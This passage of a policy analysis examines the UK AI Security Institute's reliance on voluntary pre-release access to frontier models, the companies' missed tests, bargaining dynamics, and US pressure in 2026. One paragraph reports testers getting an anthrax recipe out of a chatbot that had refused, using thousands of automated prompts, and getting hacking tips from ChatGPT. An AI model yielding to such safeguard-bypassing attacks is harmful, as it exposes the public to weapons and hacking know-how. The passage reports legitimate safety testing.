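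There is less evidence that companies gained a say in how the tests were designed. UK AISI holds technical discussions with a company's staff before and during an evaluation, and it wants to learn from them which methods bring out a model's abilities. OpenAI built special versions of its systems for the British testers. Raconteur, a British business magazine, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to the differences between British and American tests. The companies clearly influenced the conditions of testing, but UK AISI designs and reviews its experiments before it receives a model, and it has tried to avoid revealing its full methods to developers.

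A company can influence the results more simply by deciding who gets access. Interviewees told the Ada Lovelace Institute that access often depended on an evaluator's relationship with the company, and one said this could compromise the evaluator's independence. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME of his own institute, adding that this was hard to avoid under purely voluntary arrangements. Companies can still refuse access, as Anthropic did when it kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release tests (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

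Finally, the companies got confidentiality. UK AISI gives code names to each main company and each pre-release test, and it restricts information to the staff who need it. Some secrecy is necessary, because a published list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. But TIME found that the institute often did not disclose its results or whether a company had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. In those cases, voters and most members of Parliament could not tell whether a company had fixed a danger the government had found before releasing the model.

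## Did the companies deliver the early access they promised?

By January 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each let UK AISI test at least one frontier model before its public release. By the end of March that year, Anthropic and Google had also each released a leading model without letting UK AISI test it first. It is unclear whether those releases broke a promise, because British ministers described a firmer agreement than the one they published.

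### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and AI companies to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. A week later, a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023) listed a joint agreement to test the safety of frontier models before and after release.

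Matt Clifford, a technology investor, had helped prepare the summit as Sunak's representative. On 8 November he told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that nine companies had agreed to work with governments, including national security staff, to test their next models for extreme risks before release. When an MP asked whether the companies had agreed to full access, Clifford said the published statement committed them to access "consistent with pre-deployment testing".

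The UK government's published text contains no commitment to early access. The companies and governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and acknowledged that somebody should assess new models before and after deployment. Developers were responsible for testing their own models and managing the risks. Governments were to ensure that outside evaluations took place, but only for models "developed within their countries" and under local law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta develop their models mainly in the United States, so on this wording the US government was more responsible for those evaluations than the UK government. The text did reserve other governments' right to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries.

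Observers disagreed about what the companies had agreed to at the summit. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, reported that the companies had agreed to let government agencies examine their models. UKTN wrote in *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* that it was unclear whether the plan was voluntary or binding. When reports of missed tests appeared the next spring, some commentators accused the companies of breaking their word, while others pointed out that no company had publicly promised UK AISI anything specific. Accounts also differed on which companies were involved. Sunak's pledge of June 2023 covered three, Clifford counted nine, and the Ada Lovelace Institute named four: Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

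The companies probably agreed to something, at least informally. Clifford, who had helped organise the talks, told MPs that the government was negotiating "hugely complex" access agreements with the three companies from June. No company seems to have publicly contradicted Sunak's account. But an informal understanding that testing should happen is much weaker than a promise to deliver a particular model by a particular date. Clifford acknowledged its limited legal force: "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow."

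### From Bletchley to the first early tests

Three months after the summit, the companies still wanted to know how long testing would take and what would happen if UK AISI found a fault, according to a Financial Times report that Gale (2024) relayed in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* named Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies.

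MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* reports that the government replied that it would share findings with developers "as appropriate" and expected them to act on any risks before launch. The government could not require them to act, and it had already announced that UK AISI would take no responsibility for release decisions. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, had told PoliticsHome soon after the summit that ministers would have to act if they found something dangerous, but that the mechanism "has not been determined".

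The UK AI Safety Institute reported that February that it had begun testing models before deployment, but didn't name them. One was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out that month. In March, Anthropic released Claude 3, then among the most capable models available, without first giving the institute time to test it.

POLITICO reported in April, citing four people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not given UK AISI early access to them. Anthropic had yet to give any either. In the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, only Google DeepMind had shared its models, and the other three companies had failed to. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told POLITICO, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." He added that Anthropic was working with the institute on how governments might do it. He seems not to have denied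 that Anthropic had agreed to such testing.

The Commons committee responded to the report in May by asking the government to name any developer that had refused access and to give the developer's reasons, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. It also asked which models the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) had tested early, and whether any developer had declined to make changes. Computer Weekly asked the department whether it had tested all the models the companies had agreed to provide, but got no response. That month, AISI published its first technical results, from April tests of models that were already public.

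The companies' record then improved. TIME reported in January 2025 that UK AISI had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Gemini Ultra. No outlet had previously reported the Gemini Ultra test, which two people familiar with it said had found no significant new risks. The other 13 models may all have been public already, so the total is a poor measure of early access.

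*UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that officials wanted to work with more companies and thought legislation would make this easier. Wiggin's *Governance of AI* records that the government told the Commons committee in January 2025 that it was still working to secure access agreements for testing before and after deployment. Sunak had announced the original pledge nineteen months earlier.

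### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had been the first company known to give UK AISI an unreleased model, but it did not do so with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It told TIME in August 2025 that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it. Google was also slow to publish its safety findings:

- 25 March 2025: Google released the model, which it advertised as ahead of rivals by "meaningful margins", without a safety report.
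- 3 April: Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the report was missing because this was an "experimental" release, and that Google had already run safety tests. Days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.
- 16 April: Google published a model card, a document describing the model, with a brief section on safety.
- 28 April: Google added 17 pages of test results. They showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

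Fortune (2025) argued that Google, by releasing a model without a report, broke its promise to the White House to publish one for every major release more powerful than the existing frontier. Google would have found it hard to argue that the promise didn't cover the model, because it was advertising the model as better than everyone else's.

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). Volunteers for PauseAI, a campaign group, had emailed their MPs asking them to sign. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and members of the devolved legislatures. They based the accusation on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and 15 other companies had signed around the Seoul summit in May 2024. They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to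 publish a timetable for safety reports, and to state for each release which governments and outside groups had tested the model and when.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments, including those from Seoul. It also said that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", as part of its development process, in a statement quoted in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). That was misleading about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the institute received only after its public release.

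The letter makes a stronger case on disclosure than on testing. As the letter quotes them, the Seoul commitments called for outside evaluators to contribute before deployment only "as appropriate", and for companies to disclose how governments were involved "if at all". A company could therefore comply without giving UK AISI any access, as long as it disclosed this. But Google took five months to confirm publicly that the institute had received the model, and had earlier not answered a journalist's question about this.

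The voluntary system continued after Google's lapse. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all still sharing models with British and American testers that September.

### Scores for the White House commitments

In August 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* offered the first systematic check on whether the 16 signatories of the White House commitments had kept them. (Apple had joined the original 15 in July 2024.)

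The four researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, taken word for word from the text, and searched for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 363, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

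The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The scores for information sharing, and for the range of risks tested, were uneven:

| What a company had to show | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming that covered every risk area in the commitment | 2 |
| Sharing information with other companies | 9 |
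| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 |
| Belonging to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Belonging to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |

All 16 companies got credit for belonging to a forum because they had joined a consortium run by US AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with government because they had signed access agreements with US AISI in August 2024. The commitments alone had produced no public evidence of such sharing in their first thirteen months.

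A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so it can be unfair to a company. Google scored zero for sharing information with government, although it had given Gemini Ultra to UK AISI to test. TIME reported the test two weeks after the study's cutoff, citing anonymous sources, and the researchers counted only what companies had disclosed themselves. They acknowledged that the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments.

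The opposite error is also possible, because a company can score well for things it would have done anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. The researchers suspected that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better, which seems plausible because those companies had helped write them.

### The companies' reasons

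Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told POLITICO in April 2024 that companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction". He added that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His objection was reasonable, because ten countries and the European Union had backed the Bletchley text. If each had wanted to test a model for two weeks, one at a time, testing would have taken five months. The text also gave the leading role to the government of the country where a company built its models.

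But when Clegg said this, US AISI had not announced an access agreement with any company, and neither of the first two it announced four months later was with Meta. Companies could also have avoided duplication by letting one institute test on behalf of several. Governments had planned at Bletchley to share results, and the British and American institutes later ran joint tests.

**Short release schedules.** Clifford told MPs that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 after finishing it in the summer of 2022, when it had no serious competitor offering a chatbot. He expected much stronger commercial pressure to release the next model early, since every month of testing would delay sales. The companies' question about how long the tests would take was therefore reasonable, because a company can't plan a launch around government testing without knowing whether it will take five days or five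 weeks. But UK AISI could not easily set a timetable for testing a model it had not seen.

Some early access may not have happened because the terms were still unsettled. The agreements had to deal with trade secrets, intellectual property and security, and in early 2024 the institute was a few months old. This is a fair explanation for Claude 3 but a poor one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released more than a year after letting the institute test Gemini Ultra.

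Google and OpenAI each decided for itself whether its promise applied to a model. Google could call a model "experimental" even when hundreds of millions of people had access to it. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many tests. OpenAI's argument is more defensible than Google's, since a weaker model is less likely to bring new dangers.

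### What a government could do about a missed test

A government that did not get early access could still test the model after its release, as UK AISI did in April 2024. Testing after release is tolerable for a model that runs on the company's own computers, because the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model if testers find a danger. It is much worse for a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. Clifford told MPs that governments needed to test such models in full, because users could do anything with them. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so its refusal mattered most, and its executive was the most open about not wanting a British test.

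Governments could also complain publicly. Anthropic gave UK AISI early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet within months of the POLITICO report, and after 60 parliamentarians wrote to Google, it disclosed when it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro. Publicity may have helped in both cases, although Anthropic was already in talks with the institute. But UK AISI depended on the companies' goodwill for its next test, so it had good reason to leave public criticism to journalists and backbenchers.

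The companies' promises had some value even though nobody could enforce them. UK AISI tested several important models early, which no government had done before 2023. But the companies chose which models it saw and when, so the institute could not count on testing the next one. Officials would especially want to see a model that a company was rushing to release, and they had no guarantee of access to it.

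The vagueness of the Bletchley agreement suited both sides at first. Sunak had an agreement to announce, and the companies had given up very little. The vagueness became a problem for the government once companies released models untested, because officials could not identify a specific commitment that anyone had broken. A promise that specified the agency, the number of days and the meaning of "release" would have been no more enforceable in court, but MPs could have checked whether a company had kept it.

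Ministers were still using imprecise language in 2026. In May, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told the Commons that the institute had "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos, according to Westminster Brief. He did not say how many of those models it had tested. Four months later, the US government asked companies to withhold new models from Britain.

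## Did dependence weaken the British government's later bargaining position?

UK AISI does its most valuable work on unreleased models, which only the companies can supply. Critics of the voluntary deals worried that relying on voluntary access would lead ministers to ask companies for less, because the government would lose more if talks failed.

A government with a lot to lose may still press AI companies hard, and even one with little to lose may ask for nothing because it wants investment. Showing that dependence weakened Britain's position therefore requires evidence that the government softened a demand because it feared losing access.

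### How an institute changes the bargain

In the simple bargaining model, cooperation on testing is worth 12, the company's fallback is 6 and the government's is 0, so the government gets 3 and the company 9. Founding an institute can raise or lower the government's fallback.

The government's fallback drops if it comes to need the access. Ministers have hired about 100 people for the institute, told voters that its work matters to national security, and built part of Britain's diplomacy on its reputation. If the companies withdrew access, ministers would have underused staff and bad press. Suppose this puts the government's fallback at −2, so that a breakdown is worse than never having started. The gain from a deal is now 12 − (−2) − 6 = 8, and each side gets half. The government ends up with −2 + 4 = 2 and the company with 6 + 4 = 10.

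The government's fallback rises if its testers can learn a lot without the company's help, for instance by attacking models that are already public. If it rises to 2, the gain from a deal is 12 − 2 − 6 = 4. Split evenly, that gain leaves the government with 2 + 2 = 4 and the company with 6 + 2 = 8.

One institute can have both effects, and they cancel out if they are equally strong. Skilled testers may also make cooperation more valuable, because the company gets better help. Suppose they raise the total from 12 to 14 while the government's fallback stays at −2. The gain from cooperating is then 14 + 2 − 6 = 10, and splitting it equally gives the government 3 and the company 11. The government is back where it began, but only because there is more to share. It still has more to lose from a quarrel, so generous access is poor evidence of a strong bargaining position.

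### What officials know to ask for

A government may also ask for too little because it doesn't know what to ask for. Through information capture, companies can steer policy by controlling what officials know. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about the industry's influence on American AI policy. Nine mentioned information management, such as companies choosing which facts reach policymakers, while 15 mentioned agenda-setting and 13 mentioned advocacy. These figures record what the experts believed and don't measure how often any of the methods worked.

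Information capture can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a company shows an institute its safeguards in detail but says little about how it trains its models. The institute's researchers write about safeguards, ministers read their briefings, and the resulting bill covers safeguards well but leaves out training. Everyone has behaved reasonably, but the company has in effect chosen what the bill covers. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI roughly this mixture of access in 2025.

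Wei and colleagues recommended more technical expertise in government, and Britain has gone further than most countries in acquiring it. The New York Times described how four of the institute's experts got an anthrax recipe from a chatbot that had at first refused to give one. They used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. The same team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. A government with testers like these can check for itself whether a company's safeguards work.

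Expertise helps much less with facts that only the company holds. The institute's researchers can test a finished model to find out what it does, but they can't work out from its answers what the company plans to train next. Britain is now fairly well protected against information capture about finished models, but is still exposed to it about companies' training plans.

### Mythos and the September refusal

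In April 2026, according to The New York Times, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a model the company had kept from general release because of its hacking capabilities. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely.

In 2023 officials were trying to work out what "early or priority access" meant. Three years later they were testing Mythos, a model that most of Anthropic's own customers could not use. That would be surprising if dependence had steadily eroded Britain's position. But Anthropic also stood to gain, because it had made an alarming statement about its own product that a respected government tester could confirm or correct. The episode therefore fits the case in which the total value of a deal grows at least as well as the one in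 which Britain's fallback improves.

Five months later, Anthropic reportedly withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called this the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release evaluations, although Anthropic had also released Claude 3 in 2024 before the institute could test it.

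The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this was its policy on new frontier models "because they're American companies". Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

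The bargaining model does not account for a third party that can forbid the deal. Britain had passed no frontier AI law and had stayed on good terms with Anthropic, but neither protected its access. If officials had been holding back their demands to keep their access to the models, that restraint gave them less security than they thought.

The White House reversed its ban within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by AI minister Kanishka Narayan. Britain therefore recovered its access through diplomacy with the US government, and the institute's technical skill presumably helped only by giving Narayan something to offer.

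Up to the summer of 2026, dependence had not worsened Britain's access. Companies missed some tests, but access had become earlier and deeper. It was still insecure, however, and the September episode created another way Britain could lose it.

### What the institute publishes

Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, gave the most direct testimony that dependence affects behaviour when he spoke to TIME about preserving relationships with the companies. He described an incentive, but did not say that the institute had suppressed a finding to please anyone. Judging whether the institute acted on that incentive requires the evidence on publication.

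The institute withheld its results and the companies' responses, citing security and intellectual property. Security is a weaker reason once a company has fixed the flaw. It also doesn't prevent the institute from announcing that it reported a serious problem and whether the company responded.

Protecting intellectual property is closer to a condition of access, since a company would be unlikely to show its safeguards to testers who might describe them in public. But inspectors with legal powers also have to keep trade secrets, as the American officials who run compulsory industry surveys do. Some secrecy would therefore remain even if Britain had a statutory right to test models, and only secrecy beyond that can count as an effect of dependence.

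The institute has also published many uncomfortable findings. Its tests in the spring of 2026 showed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours. Later that year, it found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. It has also reported safety gaps in every leading model.

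These findings strain the institute's relationship with a developer to different degrees. A report that a new model is very good at hacking alarms the public, but it also advertises the model's capability. A report that the model's safeguards fail has no such benefit for the company. The institute published the Mythos results within six days, which shows that it can work fast and in public, but this is a fairly easy test of its independence. A harder test would be to publish a detailed report on a named model's broken safeguards against the developer's wishes.

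The New York Times agreed to withhold the name of the chatbot in the anthrax test for safety reasons, which was sensible because some readers would have tried the same thing. The same article named ChatGPT as the product that had provided hacking tips, so the institute doesn't always shield companies from embarrassment.

By October 2026 Irving had left the institute. According to Butcher, he told the Guardian that AI companies lacked the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Former officials in any field tend to speak more freely than serving ones, so the contrast with his earlier caution is suggestive at most.

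Dependence has probably made the institute more reticent, since its own chief scientist described the incentive and it withholds more about companies' responses than security requires. The size of the effect is unknown, but one could estimate it by comparing the institute's reports on models it received early with its reports on models whose weights anyone can download, which it needs nobody's permission to test. If the institute were equally blunt about both, the need to keep companies' goodwill would be a poor explanation for what it leaves out.

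### The bill that Labour promised

Legislation matters most to the claim, because a legal right to test models is the largest thing Britain could have demanded. Labour promised something like it and then didn't deliver:

- June 2024: Labour's election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models".
- July 2024: After Labour won the election, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, promised to seek suitable requirements for these developers but did not name an AI bill.
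- September 2024: The government was drafting a bill, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024).
- February 2025: The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, which they had planned to publish before Christmas, as they sought to align themselves with the Trump administration.
- June 2025: The same newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, so that ministers could prepare a broader bill that also dealt with copyright.
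- September 2026: A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill.

The 2024 draft bill was fairly modest. According to media reports cited by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, it would have made companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turned UK AISI into an arm's-length body, which the state funds but ministers don't run from day to day. TIME pointed out that new laws could also require companies to share information with the government, which would reduce UK AISI's need to stay friendly with them.

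UK AISI's need for goodwill did influence ideas about the bill. The Tony Blair Institute's paper, which drew on people from industry, universities and civil society, argued that UK AISI should not become a regulator because this would undermine its position as a trusted technical body. It said UK AISI should keep a "collaborative and productive relationship with industry". There is a reasonable argument for this apart from any fear of losing companies' goodwill, since people may trust scientific advice more when the adviser doesn't also impose penalties. The paper used the need for good relations to argue about who should hold regulatory powers, but still supported binding duties on well-resourced developers to manage and report risks.

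Government spending had already favoured the voluntary route. According to the same paper, ministers had allocated £10 million to prepare existing regulators for AI and £400 million to UK AISI until the end of the decade. The regulators had legal powers in their own fields but little expertise in AI, while the institute had the expertise but no legal powers. Giving the institute 40 times as much money would naturally make more of the government's AI policy depend on the institute's access to companies' models.

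The timing of the delay doesn't fit the claim well, though. UK AISI already depended on voluntary access when Labour made its promise and when officials were drafting the bill, so that dependence can't easily explain why ministers wanted a law in September 2024 but had put it off by February 2025. At about that time, the institute was also working on "capability thresholds", levels of dangerous ability that might trigger stricter regulation, so its staff don't seem to have thought of their tests as a substitute for law.

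The institute plausibly had more to lose each year, as it grew and as the models became more dangerous, which could be said in the claim's defense. But other things changed much more abruptly that winter.

### Investment, Washington and indecision

One of them was the push for economic growth. Ministers wanted AI companies to invest in Britain and help modernise public services. During 2025 they made agreements with companies that the bill would have regulated. In February the government signed a memorandum with Anthropic on using AI in public services, on the day it renamed the institute. In July Google Cloud agreed to help replace outdated government computer systems and train up to 100,000 civil servants. Later that month OpenAI signed a memorandum that covered data centres, public services and a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI.

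The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI were not legally binding and did not rule out legislation. They could still affect bargaining by putting several things that ministers wanted into one relationship. A minister who quarrelled with OpenAI over compulsory testing might now worry about data centres and public services as well. In the model, this would lower the government's fallback further, although the companies would also risk losing a large customer.

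TIME made a similar point about the Labour government, which had reason not to antagonise companies that could expand Britain's AI sector, worth £5.8 billion in 2023, or withdraw from it. But this is dependence on investment, which a government that had never founded a testing institute would also have felt. TIME's point therefore supports a different criticism from the one about voluntary access.

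American politics changed at the same time, when Trump returned to office in January 2025 opposed to binding rules for AI developers. Rachovitsa describes in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* how Britain then moved towards American priorities. Both countries refused to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit in February. Britain changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security", and the institute removed references to matters such as "societal impacts" and "public accountability" from its public material. But Britain also helped lead joint tests by an international network of AI institutes after the Americans had stopped taking part.

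The Guardian also attributed the February delay to alignment with Washington. Given this and the timing, American pressure explains what happened that winter better than the institute's dependence does. Britain may have been anticipating American displeasure more than responding to a specific threat, and it would have had trade and defence in mind as well as AI.

Changes of government explain less of the delay. The 2024 election replaced a party reluctant to legislate with one that had promised to, which should have made a bill more likely. Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister by September 2026, which may have added to the delay, but by then the bill was already well over a year late.

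Ministers may also have been unable to decide what they wanted. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. The plan to add copyright to the bill probably made agreement harder, because it brought a dispute between technology companies and the creative industries into a law about dangerous models.

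### Burnham's position in late 2026

Burnham faced much stronger demands for legislation than Starmer had. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked him to support a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government rejected the ban, but its spokesperson said that ministers should not assume the existing rules would always be sufficient (Business Quarter, 2026, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*). In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

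In October the government sought more power over AI companies than would be expected if dependence had weakened its bargaining position. It proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Ministers could also order developers to test their own models, and sanction companies that refused. A developer could fall under the clause as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre relied on its model.

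Smith opposed the clause and so had reason to emphasise its breadth. Even on a narrower reading, the clause suggests that the government was not too frightened to make demands, especially as ministers introduced it within about two weeks of regaining access to American models. Losing access for a month may have persuaded some ministers that goodwill was not enough.

At the end of November, Burnham spoke firmly about the danger of AI but was cautious about domestic law. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) records that he told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that nations must agree on a principle that humans always keep control of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek common safeguards during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies before introducing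 a British AI bill.

On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a blunter reason for waiting. He told the BBC that a legal step would be a problem if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He did not want the law to require independent testing before release. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quoted him as saying that removing the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law.

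Here a senior minister did connect a softer demand with a fear of losing access, which supports the claim. But Reynolds seems to have meant mainly access to the best models for British people and businesses, and Britain would depend on American products in that sense even if it had never struck a deal over testing. The Guardian reported that officials feared UK AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created, which is closer to the original claim that Constantin relayed.

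That report is the best evidence that reliance on voluntary access has weakened Britain's bargaining position on legislation. It describes the fears of unnamed officials but doesn't show that those fears decided the policy. It also comes more than two years after Labour's promise, so it is better evidence of why ministers were still waiting in December 2026 than of why they stopped in early 2025.

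Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the European Union. The EU has a law on frontier models and Britain doesn't, but the difference is only four percentage points, and other European laws may account for part of it. On these figures, a law looks more likely to delay some releases than to cut off Britain's access to models. However, the figures cover models that companies were putting on sale, and a company that accepts a delay to its European launch might still resent a compulsory test. The Labour MP Liam Byrne argued that Parliament could set terms for AI sold in Britain, which assumes that companies would rather comply than leave.

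Other parts of the British state were less cautious than Reynolds. Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm. She and Reynolds may have wanted the same tests and disagreed only about whether Britain could insist on them.

Burnham's international plan is a reasonable response to Britain's weak bargaining position. A company can threaten to withhold its models from one medium-sized market, but it could hardly threaten all the G20 countries at once, so a common rule would weaken its position where a British law might not. The plan is also a convenient way to postpone a bill, since the G20 includes the United States, and Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

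## Could the United States get more from companies by applying pressure?

In 2026 the Trump administration pressed AI companies much harder than Britain ever had. It threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act (DPA), issued an order that led the company to take its two newest models offline, and asked OpenAI to hold back a launch. Officials gained a say in when companies released models and to whom. They probably didn't learn much more about the models, because federal testers had early access before most of the pressure began.

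The US government had ways to apply pressure that the UK government lacked. It is a large customer for AI, and it controls exports from the country where most leading developers are based. The year 2026 is therefore a useful test of whether a stronger government gets more access. The test is imperfect because models also became much better at hacking that year, which gave companies and officials more reason to cooperate even without threats.

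### The Pentagon's ultimatum

On Tuesday 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said he would otherwise use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make the company supply its technology. The dispute was over Anthropic's contract, which barred the armed forces from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had originally agreed to these limits, but in January Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

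Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry. Biden had relied on the much milder power to collect information in Title VII. The government regularly uses Title I to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue, and nobody disputed that it could do this with Claude. To get Claude without Anthropic's conditions, the government would probably have needed broader, largely untested powers to make a company accept a contract or to allocate its services.

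The legal answer depended on whether Claude without those conditions was still the same product. The government could argue that it was, since the model and its weights would not change. Anthropic could reply that the conditions were part of the service and that it sold no version without them. The regulations normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thought the question was open but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

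The government's case would have been weaker if it had wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. In a similar dispute a decade earlier, a federal magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the government unlock an iPhone. But that case arose under a different law, and the DPA explicitly grants the power to compel.

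Hegseth's threat could have changed Anthropic's mind without a win in court, but it didn't. The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work. The two sides were still litigating the designation that summer, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. As Rozenshtein had pointed out, the designation was hard to reconcile with the earlier threat, because the government was calling Anthropic's technology both a danger to its supply chain and essential to national defence.

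The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on its use of Claude, which it had already bought. If Anthropic had given in, officials would have learned nothing new about how the company trained its models or what the next one could do. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. Other leading companies had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted them for classified work. A government that wants to test an unreleased model can get it only from the company developing it, so it would be in a weaker position than Hegseth was.

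Hegseth's failure is therefore poor evidence about whether pressure can get the government access to models for testing. The dispute showed that a company could fight the government over one issue and cooperate on another. During the litigation, Anthropic worked with American officials on a new executive order and let them test its next model before release.

### Testing agreements in May

On 5 May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering tests before and after release and joint security research. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it now had arrangements with five developers, not including Meta.

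These agreements are the clearest expansion of American access in 2026, and no public threat preceded them. The companies may have expected one, since Anthropic had announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April and the administration was already considering a system of government review. A company that expected new rules had reason to show that voluntary testing worked. But Google and Microsoft also had commercial reasons to want expert testing. The word "may" also leaves developers free to decide whether to supply an unprotected model.

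Chris Fall, then CAISI's new director, said the agreements would help the centre "scale our work in the public interest", according to MeriTalk. But the centre's budget didn't grow with the number of companies. Congress gave it $10 million for the year, which would be $2 million per developer if the centre did no other work.

### A voluntary order with a classified test

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of models with advanced hacking abilities. It works in three steps:

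1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks, meaning secret standard tests, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
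3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of helping organisations such as power companies and banks to strengthen their defences.

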